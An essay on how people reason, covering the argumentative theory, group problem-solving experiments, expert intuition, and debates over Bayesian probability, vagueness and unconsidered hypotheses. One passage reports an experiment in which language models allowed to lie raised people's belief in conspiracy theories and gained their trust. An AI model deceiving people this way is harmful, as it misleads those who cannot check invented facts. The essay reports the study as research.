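Someone who sees a wet pavement and concludes that it has rained is aware of the conclusion but not of the process that produced it. People form most of their beliefs through unconscious inference of this kind. Mercier and Sperber reserve the word "reasoning" for cases where a person is aware of both a conclusion and the grounds for it. Even then, the sense that the grounds are good enough comes from intuition. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" convinces most people at once, though philosophers still dispute what makes it a good argument.

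On the theory's evolutionary account, listeners gain a great deal from what others tell them but risk being misled, so they consider how reliable the speaker is and whether the claim fits what they already know. A speaker with no special authority can still persuade them by showing that rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent with things they already accept. Speakers therefore gain from finding arguments, and listeners gain from telling good ones from bad.

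If reasoning evolved for such exchanges, people should be one-sided when they produce arguments and demanding when they assess them. A speaker has little use for the other side's case, and can sensibly open with a weak argument because the listener's objections will show which parts need more support. Mercier and Sperber therefore see confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that favours what one already believes, as normal behaviour for someone making a case.

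Many experiments fit this picture. People defending an opinion to a silent experimenter seldom think of counterarguments, yet in a 1996 study everyone quickly found objections to a claim that wasn't theirs. In 1979 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo played students arguments for a compulsory final exam. Strong arguments worked much better than weak ones among students who would have to take the exam. The strong arguments included data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed such an exam, while the weak ones included a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take such exams because graduate students had to.

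The need to justify a choice can also lead people to choose what they would enjoy less. When Christopher Hsee asked people to choose between a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach and a small one shaped like a heart, 68% chose the cockroach, although 54% thought they would enjoy the heart more. Mercier and Sperber argue that size and price are easier to defend as reasons than disgust is.

### The card puzzle in groups

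The answer to Wason's card puzzle is to turn over A and 7. Nobody disputes this once they understand it, so the puzzle is a good test of whether discussion helps. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to students working alone and in groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 70% of the groups that worked together from the start and 80% of the groups whose members had first tried it alone. Each group figure comes from just ten groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites later experiments with smaller gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

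The groups' success doesn't seem to be fully explained by one member knowing the answer and the others deferring. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a group of five or six has only about a 40% chance of including one of them. In many such experiments, groups reached the right answer when no member had it at the start, because different people were right about different parts of the problem. Mercier and Sperber also cite transcripts in which most people gave up their first answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong. Greater motivation doesn't seem to explain the groups' success either, since paying people for correct answers hardly helps.

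People can apparently learn from each other's answers, and from their own gains and losses, without anyone arguing for an answer. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and people learned as much about the puzzle as they did in ordinary groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu think this happened because the auctions pooled people's information and the payoffs gave them feedback.

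Working in a group can also make reasoning worse. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically. One of the invalid arguments was that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, which makes it easy to miss that it doesn't follow. Students working alone recognised 61% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while groups recognised 50%. Groups did better on valid arguments.

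The evidence that groups did worse is weaker than the published test suggests, because the test counted each member separately even though each group gave one joint answer. In a second study, with 115 students, groups again did better on valid arguments, but discussion didn't improve their judgments of invalid ones. The argumentative theory offers a natural explanation, which is that when everyone in a group already believes a conclusion, nobody has much reason to attack the argument for it.

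### People who rejected their own arguments

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues got people to judge their own arguments as if a stranger had written them. They gave 237 Americans five logic problems online. For each problem, participants chose a conclusion from a list of five and explained their choice. They then saw all five problems again, each with an answer and explanation from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers had switched the labels, so the participant's own answer and explanation appeared as the other person's, and a different answer appeared as the participant's.

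Later, 53% of the participants said they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

In a second experiment, Trouche and colleagues had 174 people answer each problem quickly, by intuition, before writing a justification. Writing the justification gave them a chance to spot mistakes, but few changed their answers. On the problem that the researchers later switched, 17% of people with a wrong answer changed it, and so did 13% of people with the right one. After the switch, people who didn't notice it rejected 69% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43% of their own arguments for right answers.

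Discover's magazine report on the work, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, points out that the analysis excluded everyone who noticed the switch, and that these people tended to be the better reasoners. Some of those who remained may not have been paying attention, though inattention would not explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. But people who had answered wrongly now saw the right answer presented as their own, which may have helped them recognise it. They were also far from expert judges, rejecting more than 40% of their good arguments.

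### Evolution and the solitary thinker

Mercier and Sperber know that evolutionary explanations can turn into just-so stories. They defend their theory by pointing out that it makes predictions that experiments could have contradicted. They also concede that most of these predictions follow from other theories too, and that hardly any archaeological evidence could show whether early humans settled disputes by argument. The experiments therefore support their description of how people reason much better than their account of why reasoning evolved.

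In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), one critic, the psychologist Jonathan Evans, grants that reasoning may have begun as argument but argues that people then adapted it to reflective thinking and to decisions with serious consequences. If he is right, the bias and laziness are still there, but they are weaker evidence about what a careful person can achieve alone.

Mathematics looks like the best example for Evans's side. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, mostly in secret, before he announced a proof in 1993. Mercier and Sperber reply to such examples that the great achievements of reasoning build on generations of other people's work, and that a few thinkers do learn to criticise their own ideas. They add that successes are easier to see than failures. Obsession with one idea served Darwin well, but they ask how many people such obsessions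 led astray, as happened to William Paley, who explained the same facts about living things by divine design.

A reviewer exposed a serious gap in Wiles's proof, and Wiles needed another year and the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to repair it. He had still got very far without critics. This is easier in mathematics than in most subjects, because each step either follows or doesn't, and a patient person can check it alone. People who reason alone about politics or technology have to rely on their own sense of which steps are plausible.

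### Numerical skill and political loyalty

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013) that better reasoning skills could make people more biased. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from a supposed trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream's users improved less often than the others (75% compared with 84%), but many people see 223 and conclude that the cream works.

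Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and his colleagues reversed the column headings for some participants, so that the right answer sometimes favoured the cream or the ban and sometimes counted against it. More numerate people did better on the skin cream table. On the handgun table, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

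This finding has not held up well. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues ran a preregistered replication and did not confirm that numerate people were more biased. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans. The evidence that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves about politics is now weak. But Mercier and Sperber cite research in which confirmation bias affected everyone to some degree, whatever their intelligence or open-mindedness.

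The bias may not require a motive. Someone with good grounds for thinking that gun bans reduce crime has reason to recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, because they are more likely than usual to have misread it. They have less reason to recheck one that supports their view. This is a sensible use of limited effort in any one case, but over many cases it removes the mistakes that count against their view and leaves those that favor it.

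### Changing the minds of conspiracy believers

People would gain little from critics if they never gave up a belief they cared about. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether evidence could change the minds of people who believed conspiracy theories, whom many psychologists had thought nearly immune to it. Each participant described a theory they believed. Some then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, which answered their particular claims with evidence. Others talked with the model about something unrelated.

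The discussion reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. With a reduction of that size, someone who started at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 would end at about 64. So most people moved towards doubt without abandoning the theory.

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, attached an expression of concern to it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers reported that the corrected results were similar in size and statistical significance. In September Costello and colleagues posted the corrected data. The main analyses now included 2,044 believers, and the reduction was still about 20%. The political scientist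 Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

Follow-up experiments have looked for what causes the effect. In one, with 1,297 people, *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. In another, with nearly 1,000 people, it made no difference whether participants thought they were talking to a human or an AI, according to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the result also held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left early had not changed their mind.

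*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested conversations about theories that were still forming after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Five exchanges with a model lowered belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with an unrelated chat or a page of facts, so the typical person who had the conversation ended up less convinced than roughly 65% of those who hadn't. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked with the model about the first were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. The models had rebutted particular claims and also encouraged caution and critical thinking.

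These conversations seem to work better than most other methods. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which debunking reduced conspiracy beliefs only modestly. One difference is that the model replied to the reasons each person gave, as a partner in an argument would.

Arguments can also move people in the wrong direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The model argued either for the theory or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants found the models that argued for conspiracies more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards. But arguments against the theories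 produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Telling a model to give only accurate information also made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

This experiment shows a limit to the claim that people judge arguments well. Anyone can check an argument about the card puzzle by thinking about the four cards. People discussing an assassination can tell whether a conclusion follows from the supposed facts, but they can't tell from the conversation whether those facts are true, so an invented fact can make a bad argument look strong.

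### Experts who cannot give their reasons

Some of the best human judgment involves no arguments. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders of fire crews choose what to do at a burning building. They expected the commanders to compare two options, but most considered only one. A commander recognised the kind of fire from long experience, thought of a plausible action and imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, the crew did it; otherwise the commander adjusted it or went on to the next most plausible action. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision.

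Nurses in a unit for newborn babies could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Daniel Kahneman had learned to distrust such intuition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he remained just as confident in each new one. He later called this the illusion of validity.

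Kahneman and Klein compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. Experts can develop reliable intuition if their surroundings contain regular cues to what will happen next and they have had enough chance to learn them. *Naturalistic Decision-making or Algorithmic Practice* (2009), a summary of their paper, adds that the learner needs rapid feedback. A fire commander can develop such intuition because fires spread in regular ways and the commander soon sees whether a decision worked. People can't tell from how certain they feel whether these conditions hold, as Kahneman's own experience had shown.

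Even where some regularity exists, people apply what they know inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a simple formula for each clinician that imitated how that person weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. This supports the rationalist habit of writing judgments down as numbers, at least where someone can compare the numbers with outcomes.

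### Reasoning with no critic and no results

Reasoning is least reliable when someone works alone on a long argument about something nobody has yet observed. The same person makes each step and judges whether it is good enough, usually while already favouring the conclusion. Adding detail may make them more confident without improving the argument. Results can't correct the intuitions behind each step, as they do for a fire commander, and no opponent has an interest in finding the weak step. Arguments about future AI often lack this kind of feedback.

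Other people can supply some of the objections that a person reasoning alone misses. Forecasters who use the Delphi method criticise one another's predictions and have to justify their own, and Mercier and Sperber cite the method's good record as evidence that exchanging arguments can put confirmation bias to use. A forum that rewarded people for finding mistakes might do the same for long arguments, if some members really disagreed with them. When people who share a view discuss it, each hears new reasons in its favour and few objections, so they tend to come away more convinced. Mercier and Sperber regard this as a product of artificial situations such as committees, but people routinely choose clubs, churches and websites where others agree with them. LessWrong's members value criticism in principle, but how well the forum works as a check depends partly on what happens when someone criticises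 a belief that most of them share.

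## Turning a question into statements that can have probabilities

People who look for the weak step in an argument need to agree on what its conclusion means. Bayes's rule presupposes this agreement, since it applies to statements that are definitely true or false, such as "the woman in the mammogram example has cancer." Questions about the future of humanity seldom come in that form.

Take the statement "humanity will be extinct in 100 years". Suppose three friends agree completely about the chances of four possible futures, with these invented figures:

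| Who is alive in 100 years | Probability |
|---|---|
| People like us | 80% |
| Only genetically altered descendants, who form a new species | 6% |
| Only uploads, meaning people whose minds run on computers | 4% |
| None of these | 10% |

Ann counts altered descendants and uploads as human, so she puts the chance of extinction at 10%. Ben counts neither and says 20%. Cara counts the altered descendants but not the uploads and says 14%. A stranger who heard only the three numbers would think the friends disagreed about what will happen. Conversely, two people who both said 15% might expect quite different futures.

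The friends could clear this up in a minute by talking. Some critics of Bayesianism think clearing things up this way is a large part of good reasoning, and that probability theory contributes little to it.

### Statements about relations

David Chapman, whose complaints prompted Yudkowsky's distinction between laws and tools, makes a technical version of this case in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on his website Meaningness. He disputes E. T. Jaynes's view that the rules of probability are the only consistent rules for inference of any kind. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), Jaynes wrote that probabilities express "fundamentally logical inferences". Chapman objects that there is more than one logic, and that Jaynes had extended a weak one.

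Propositional logic deals with whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", and ignores what is inside them. From "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", it follows that Socrates is mortal. The conclusion doesn't follow in propositional logic, which represents the three statements as a, b and c, because the letters don't show that two of the statements are about Socrates.

Predicate logic opens the statements up. It has variables such as x, symbols for properties and relations, and two quantifiers, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). "All men are mortal" becomes ∀x (man(x) → mortal(x)), and putting Socrates in place of x gives the conclusion. One quantifier can also go inside another, which makes it possible to relate different things. "Every vertebrate has a father" becomes

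∀x (vertebrate(x) → ∃y father(y, x))

Probability theory, like propositional logic, takes statements whole. Chapman illustrates the difficulty with Lewis Carroll's snarks, some of which are dangerous boojums. One might write P(boojum | snark) = 0.4, where the bar means "given". Readers understand that the snark and the boojum are the same creature, so the shorthand does no harm. But grues, monsters that eat people in dark caves, are harder to deal with. In P(grue | cave) = 0.7 and P(eaten | grue) = 0.9, the cave is not the grue, and the reader has to work out who is in the cave, what is near them and who gets eaten. With p standing for a person and c for a cave, Chapman's fuller version amounts to this:

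∀p ∀c: P(∃g (grue(g) ∧ near(g, p)) | in(p, c)) = 0.8

The statement "for any person p and cave c, the probability that some grue g is near p, given that p is in c, is 0.8" consists almost entirely of predicate logic. Probability theory treats "some grue g is near p" and "p is in c" as just names for two events.

### What Cox's theorem covers

Cox's theorem, one of the standard arguments for obeying probability theory, covers only statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". Even for these, it needs assumptions that not everyone accepts, as the computer scientist Kevin Van Horn acknowledged in his guide to the theorem, *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (2003). One assumption is that a single number can represent how plausible a statement is. Some rival systems allow a range instead, such as between 0.3 and 0.8, though Chapman doubts that these systems are much use in practice.

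Another assumption is that for almost any three plausibilities, there are statements whose plausibilities come as close to them as one likes. A single roll of a die gives only 64 different statements to consider, such as "it lands on 1 or 4", so the assumption fails and Cox's theorem in that form does not cover a die.

*Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* describes a similar theorem that Van Horn later proved without either assumption. He requires, for example, that irrelevant information leave a plausibility unchanged, and that A be less plausible than B whenever A implies B but B does not imply A. His requirements imply that the probability of a statement is the share of possible cases in which it is true. If we know only that at least one of a and b is true, there are three possible cases, and a is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3.

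This is still a theorem about propositional logic, and its answers depend on how someone has described the situation. If the only statement is "humanity will be extinct in 100 years" and there is no other information, there are two cases to count, true or false, so the answer must be 50%. A sensible answer requires information about wars, diseases and machines, which someone must first put into statements.

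### Replies to Chapman

In his reply, *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?* (2017), Van Horn accepts Chapman's main point that probability theory does not extend predicate logic, and says he had thought this "too obvious to mention". He adds that Jaynes was not versed in mathematical logic and failed to identify which logic he was extending. Van Horn sees predicate logic as a tool for building mathematical models of the world and working out their properties.

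One of Chapman's own examples shows how predicate logic and probability can work together. Suppose DNA tests on an animal called Edward give a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is his father and 0.99 that Harold is, with only a 0.01 chance that Arthur and Harold are the same animal. Chapman asks how this should change one's belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father, and says the question is outside the scope of probability theory. But his numbers are nearly enough to answer it. By ordinary probability theory, the probability that both are fathers is at least 0.98, so the probability that Edward has two different fathers is at least 0.97. Predicate logic shows that two different fathers would break the general rule, so the rule can have a probability of at most 0.03.

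In *Probability Does Extend Logic*, Brian Blais says he could find no case where probability theory gives a demonstrably wrong answer. He thinks most of Chapman's examples only show that the notation is too brief, and points out that Jaynes always wrote the background information into his formulas. In the example about Edward's fathers, Blais would compare two models, one where every vertebrate has one father and another where each has one or two.

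To use the second model, someone has to specify how often animals have two fathers. Suppose the tests always detect a second father but also report one by mistake once in 10,000 cases. If one vertebrate in 100 has two fathers, a positive test is about 100 times as probable under the second model as under the first. If one in a million does, the ratio is only 1.01, and a positive test provides almost no evidence. Blais agrees that people create models rather than derive them.

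Other LessWrong readers have argued that quantifiers are only shorthand. "All ravens are black" means that this raven is black, and that one, and so on, while "there is a white raven" means that this one is white, or that one, and so on. If the things are known and finite in number, one can write out the lists and apply probability theory as usual. A commenter under Van Horn's post gives the example of ten ravens and ten crows, each black or white. That makes 2²⁰ possible worlds, about a million, and one can assign a prior probability to each.

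Relations make the number of worlds grow much faster. Among those 20 birds, there are 380 ways to choose one as the possible father of another, so there are 2³⁸⁰ conceivable patterns of fatherhood, a number with 115 digits. A general rule such as "no bird has two fathers" rules out most of them, and predicate logic is designed to express such rules.

An endless list causes a different problem. If each raven independently has a 99% chance of being black, the chance that 1,000 ravens are all black is about 0.004%, and for infinitely many ravens it is zero. No evidence can raise a prior of zero. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had this problem with general laws. One way to avoid it is to give the law its own prior, as Blais does with his models, instead of calculating it from the probabilities for single ravens.

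Chapman is therefore right that Cox's theorem doesn't make probability theory a complete theory of inference, and Jaynes claimed too much. But Chapman hasn't shown that probability theory fails when statements involve relations. Once someone has set out the possible worlds, in any language, a Bayesian can assign probabilities to them.

### Categories without sharp edges

In predicate logic, the statement about extinction becomes

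¬∃x (human(x) ∧ alive(x, 2126))

One possible statement is "There is no x such that x is human and x is alive in 2126." This removes one ambiguity, because a single survivor would make the statement false. But Ann, Ben and Cara disagree about what "human" means, and the formula doesn't define it.

Chapman argues in his online book *In the Cells of the Eggplant* that almost every everyday category has this problem. He had finished two of the book's five parts by mid-2020. The title comes from a short dialogue in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. They can't see any, and learn that it is in the cells of the eggplant. Chapman says that it depends whether the answer was true, and that this is the wrong question anyway. In the chapter *Clouds and eggplants*, he claims that nothing outside mathematics and fundamental physics is ever definitely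 one thing or another. Even a steel ball has atoms that are neither clearly part of it nor clearly part of its surroundings.

Chapman says this is a problem for Bayesians because their mathematics requires every belief to be absolutely true or false. Some philosophers reply that sharp boundaries exist but nobody knows where they are. A man might be bald below some exact number of hairs, say 438, so doubt about a borderline case would be ordinary uncertainty. Chapman thinks nobody can seriously believe that one hair makes such a difference. It is no easier to believe that a single mutation would separate our last human descendants from the first non-human ones.

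Another response is to define the words more carefully. Chapman tries this with "fruit", which botanists might define as the seed-bearing structure of a flowering plant. This definition leaves it unclear whether a seedless banana is a fruit, or whether an eggplant is still part of a plant after someone has picked it. Each fix to the definition adds more words that need defining.

People who write forecasting questions face the same difficulty. *If humanity survives to 2100* is a prediction-market question about how high experts will later think the risk from AI was. Its definition of "humanity" includes non-biological successors that biological humans voluntarily turned into. That supports Ann's answer if the uploads chose to be uploaded, but it is unclear whether someone whose employer insisted on it would qualify. A large forecasting tournament in 2022 counted a population below 5,000 as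 extinction. Such a threshold makes counting easier, but forecasters still need to know who is part of humanity.

Chapman says that greater precision is often critical in technical work, but that scientists and engineers manage without perfect definitions because the context and their purpose usually settle what a term covers. For example, whether an old eggplant still counts as an eggplant may depend on how much someone wants moussaka. But someone has to decide which distinctions matter before applying a formal method. In *The structure of The Eggplant*, his outline of the book, Chapman describes everyday informal reasoning as necessary for formal rationality to work.

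Many rationalists could accept this. One LessWrong commenter argued that people only need to remove the ambiguities that affect an important decision, which is close to Chapman's own position. The three friends can stop using the word "extinct" and talk about the four futures instead. They might still disagree about whether a world of uploads would be a disaster, but that disagreement is mostly about values, which Karnofsky's Bayesian mindset separates from probabilities.

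### Degrees of truth

Richard Ngo took up Chapman's theme in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (October 2024), which the LessWrong editors featured. He rejects the assumption that the statements people reason about are either true or false. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away, that is probably only approximately true. Words like "large" and "quiet" apply to some things more than others, and the answer about the water is true in one sense but not in another. Ngo therefore suggests that truth comes in degrees, from 0 to 1, though he admits he can't say what it means for something to be 70% true.

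Degrees of truth solve one problem in logic. "This sentence is false" can't be true or false. But if its degree of truth is v, the claim that it is false has degree of truth 1 − v. The sentence is that claim, so v = 1 − v, and v is one half. Adding only this third value is not enough, because "this sentence is either false or half true" then has no consistent value. One commenter defending Ngo pointed to a solution by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, which allows every value from 0 to 1 and requires the rules for combining them to be continuous. This keeps the logic consistent, but it doesn't help anyone decide how true "humanity is extinct" would be in a world of uploads.

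Chapman agrees with Ngo about the problem but had already rejected this solution. He imagines Daniel, who has 10,000 hairs, mostly at the back of his head, and Erika, who has 8,000 spread evenly. People might call Daniel mostly bald and say Erika just has thin hair, although she has fewer hairs. No single scale of baldness captures this. It makes even less sense to compare how true it is that maroon is a red with how true it is that an unusual species of eggplant is an eggplant.

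Degrees of truth also combine awkwardly. Under the most common rule, "A and B" is as true as whichever of A and B is less true. So if it is half true that humanity is extinct, it is also half true that humanity is both extinct and not extinct. The probability of a contradiction, by contrast, is always zero.

### What did the speaker mean?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Ngo had described real problems but that degrees of truth would not help with them. In the shop example, it is useful to know how far off the estimate might be, which is a distance rather than a degree of truth. In the water example, people interpret the same words differently in different contexts, and a degree of truth does not show which interpretation is right.

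Wentworth would keep true and false and treat the meaning of a sentence as one more unknown. In statistics, a hidden variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what people do observe. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Wentworth would have a hidden variable for what the friend means, and would use the conversation as evidence about it. If there is a 30% chance that the friend would call a world of uploads extinct, and a 10% chance for a world of altered descendants, the probability that the friend's statement is true is

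0.10 + (0.30 × 0.04) + (0.10 × 0.06) = 0.118

Ngo replied that there may be no fact about what the friend means. A friend who has never thought about uploads, genetic engineering or people frozen in the hope of revival has no view on whether they count. The friend might answer differently depending on how the question was worded.

Wentworth answered that a Bayesian can remain uncertain about a hidden variable even after learning everything about the physical world. He compared such a variable to the temperature of a gas, in a model where temperature determines the spread of the particles' speeds. Because the number of particles is finite, someone who knew every speed would still be slightly unsure of the temperature. With a million particles, the uncertainty would be just under 0.1%. When Ngo asked what would resolve the remaining uncertainty about the friend's meaning, Wentworth said nothing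 would.

This is mathematically consistent, but the number loses much of its usual meaning. Rationalists explain a credence as a fair price for a bet, or as a frequency that somebody could check. A ticket that pays if the friend "really meant" to include uploads would never pay out. People can bet on how the friend will answer a particular question, and a hidden variable may help predict the answer, but then the statement is about the friend's answer.

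In a 2025 review of his own essay, Ngo said the exchange had not changed his mind much. He argued that vagueness, unlike uncertainty, does not follow the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence between 0.8 and 0.9 because "sphere" is vague. All points on a sphere's surface are by definition equally far from its centre, so he would also have to give at least 0.8 to the plainly false statement that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre.

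A Bayesian has a good answer, which is that "sphere" means something roughly round in the first statement but has its exact geometrical meaning in the second. If it has the rough meaning in both, it follows only that points on the Earth's surface are roughly equally far from its centre, which is true to within about half of one per cent. But someone has to notice that the meaning has changed, and probability theory doesn't provide a way to do that.

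Ngo also regretted beginning the essay with degrees of truth, since he considers most formal theories of them useless. He now thinks uncertainty arises within a fixed way of using words, while vagueness involves choosing between different ways of using them. He hopes to make this precise but hasn't yet done so.

### Reasoning with models

Ngo mainly argued that people should reason with models more than with separate statements. A model in his sense is a mathematical structure meant to describe part of the world. In the spherical model of the Earth, for example, every point on the surface is the same distance from the centre. How well the model fits the real Earth is a separate matter that depends on the purpose. It is good for astronomy but terrible for deciding where to ski. Ngo would apply degrees of truth to whole models, so Newton's physics can be closer to the truth than Aristotle's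 without being entirely true.

One commenter objected that models are made of statements, such as equations or lines of code. Ngo replied that precise statements work well inside a model but badly as descriptions of complicated parts of reality. He noticed some tension in this, because a useful model lets people make statements about reality, such as "the real value is approximately the value in my model". He suggested he might be arguing for a middle position.

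Ngo also concludes that nobody should be very confident about superintelligence, because nobody has a sophisticated model of it. A reader who reviewed the essay said that while other people would argue about which of two courses AI progress would follow, the reader gave perhaps 15% to one, 5% to the other and 80% to something different, possibly similar to one of them.

Vagueness alone doesn't support Ngo's conclusion about confidence. It explains why Ann says 10% and Ben says 20%, but both estimates include a 10% chance that no one survives by any definition. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is mostly about that outcome, so disputes about uploads hardly affect it. The objection is stronger against claims about "loss of control" or "human-level" AI, where people can agree on every event and still disagree about whether the words apply.

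In *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology* (2026), Ngo tries to make his alternative more precise. He starts from Garrabrant induction, a method for assigning credences to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a betting market in which simple computer programs bet on which statements will eventually be proved, and the market prices serve as credences. Programs that bet well grow richer and have more influence on prices.

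Ngo thinks these traders resemble scientific theories more than Bayesian hypotheses do. A trader can bet on some questions and ignore the rest, much as the law of conservation of energy makes no prediction about the half-life of tritium. Several traders can be useful at once, and none of them has to be exactly right. In this analogy, a trader's wealth is something like a theory's degree of truth.

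The essay only sketches a theory of science. Scientists give a theory some credit for explaining facts they already knew, while traders earn money only from new predictions. Scientists can also repair a theory and keep most of the credit for its past successes, but a new trader starts without the old one's winnings. Some traders make money by exploiting inconsistent prices, without any model of the world. Ngo recognises that wealth is also an imperfect measure of truth. If a rich trader divided its money among ten slightly different versions of itself, each would be about as accurate as the original but have only a tenth of the wealth. One commenter added that the traders' starting budgets in the original method are largely arbitrary.

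A betting market also needs a way to settle bets. A proof can settle a bet on a mathematical statement. But if only uploads were alive in 2126, traders who had bet on whether humans would be extinct by then could agree on every fact about that world and still not know who had won, unless the terms of the bet specified whether uploads count as human.

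## Where hypotheses come from, and what limited thinkers can compute

Someone has to think of a hypothesis before anyone can give it a probability. Bayes's rule shifts probability among the hypotheses already being considered, but it doesn't add new ones.

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Suppose an astronomer of the time had two explanations in mind. There might be an undiscovered planet near the Sun (60%), or Venus might be heavier than people thought (30%), which leaves 10% for everything else. Then repeated searches find no planet, and Earth's orbit shows no sign of a heavier Venus. Suppose this evidence has a probability of 2% if the planet exists and 1% if Venus is heavier. To update, the astronomer also needs its probability if the explanation is something nobody has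 thought of. With these invented figures, the posterior probabilities could be any of the following:

| Probability of the evidence under "something else" | Undiscovered planet | Heavier Venus | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 1% | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 18% | 5% | 77% |

The planet is four times as probable as a heavier Venus in every row. But whether the planet is probable depends on the figure in the first column, which nobody in 1859 could calculate. "Something else" makes no predictions of its own, so its figure is an average over all the theories it includes, weighted by their prior probabilities. Calculating that average would require a list of those theories. The correct theory turned out to be general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

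In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the statisticians Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding "none of the above" to a list of hypotheses can greatly change the posterior, even if someone could calculate it. They write that, for a Bayesian, the truth must be "already partially believed before it can become known".

### Theories nobody had considered

Failing to think of a theory is different from thinking it improbable. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of Kepler, who spent years trying to fit the planets' motion to circles. He was willing to give up circles, and tried several other shapes, including an oval, before the ellipse.

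In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists are usually in this position. They often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the ones they have considered. Stanford found many cases in which they had not considered it. Charles Darwin, for example, thought particles from every part of the body collected in the reproductive organs. He doesn't seem to have considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably missing good alternatives too.

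One objection to Stanford's argument is that far more people now look for alternative theories, and they have better instruments. Another is that some conclusions, such as the circulation of the blood, seem very unlikely to be overturned. The argument is strongest for theories about things that people cannot observe directly and have few independent ways to check.

Bayesians have two main responses. They can hold back some credence for unknown theories, as the astronomer did, although the table shows that this doesn't determine how they should respond when evidence arrives. Or they can follow the philosopher Wesley Salmon and compare the known theories only with one another, which is enough to choose between two theories but not to decide whether to pay for an expedition to look for the planet.

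### Evidence that everyone already knew

Einstein's theory accounted for Mercury's orbit, and physicists counted this strongly in its favour. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes's rule seems to forbid it. For a theory H and evidence E, the rule says

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

By 1915 astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over half a century, so its probability was already 1. Its probability given general relativity was also 1. Under Bayes' theorem, the anomaly therefore leaves the probability of general relativity unchanged. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

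Some Bayesians answer that we should ask how probable the evidence would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. This gives a sensible result for Mercury, but it is hard to say what else such a person would believe. Einstein had tested an earlier version of his theory against Mercury's orbit and found that it explained less than half of the anomaly. A physicist who had never heard of the anomaly might therefore have had a different theory by 1915.

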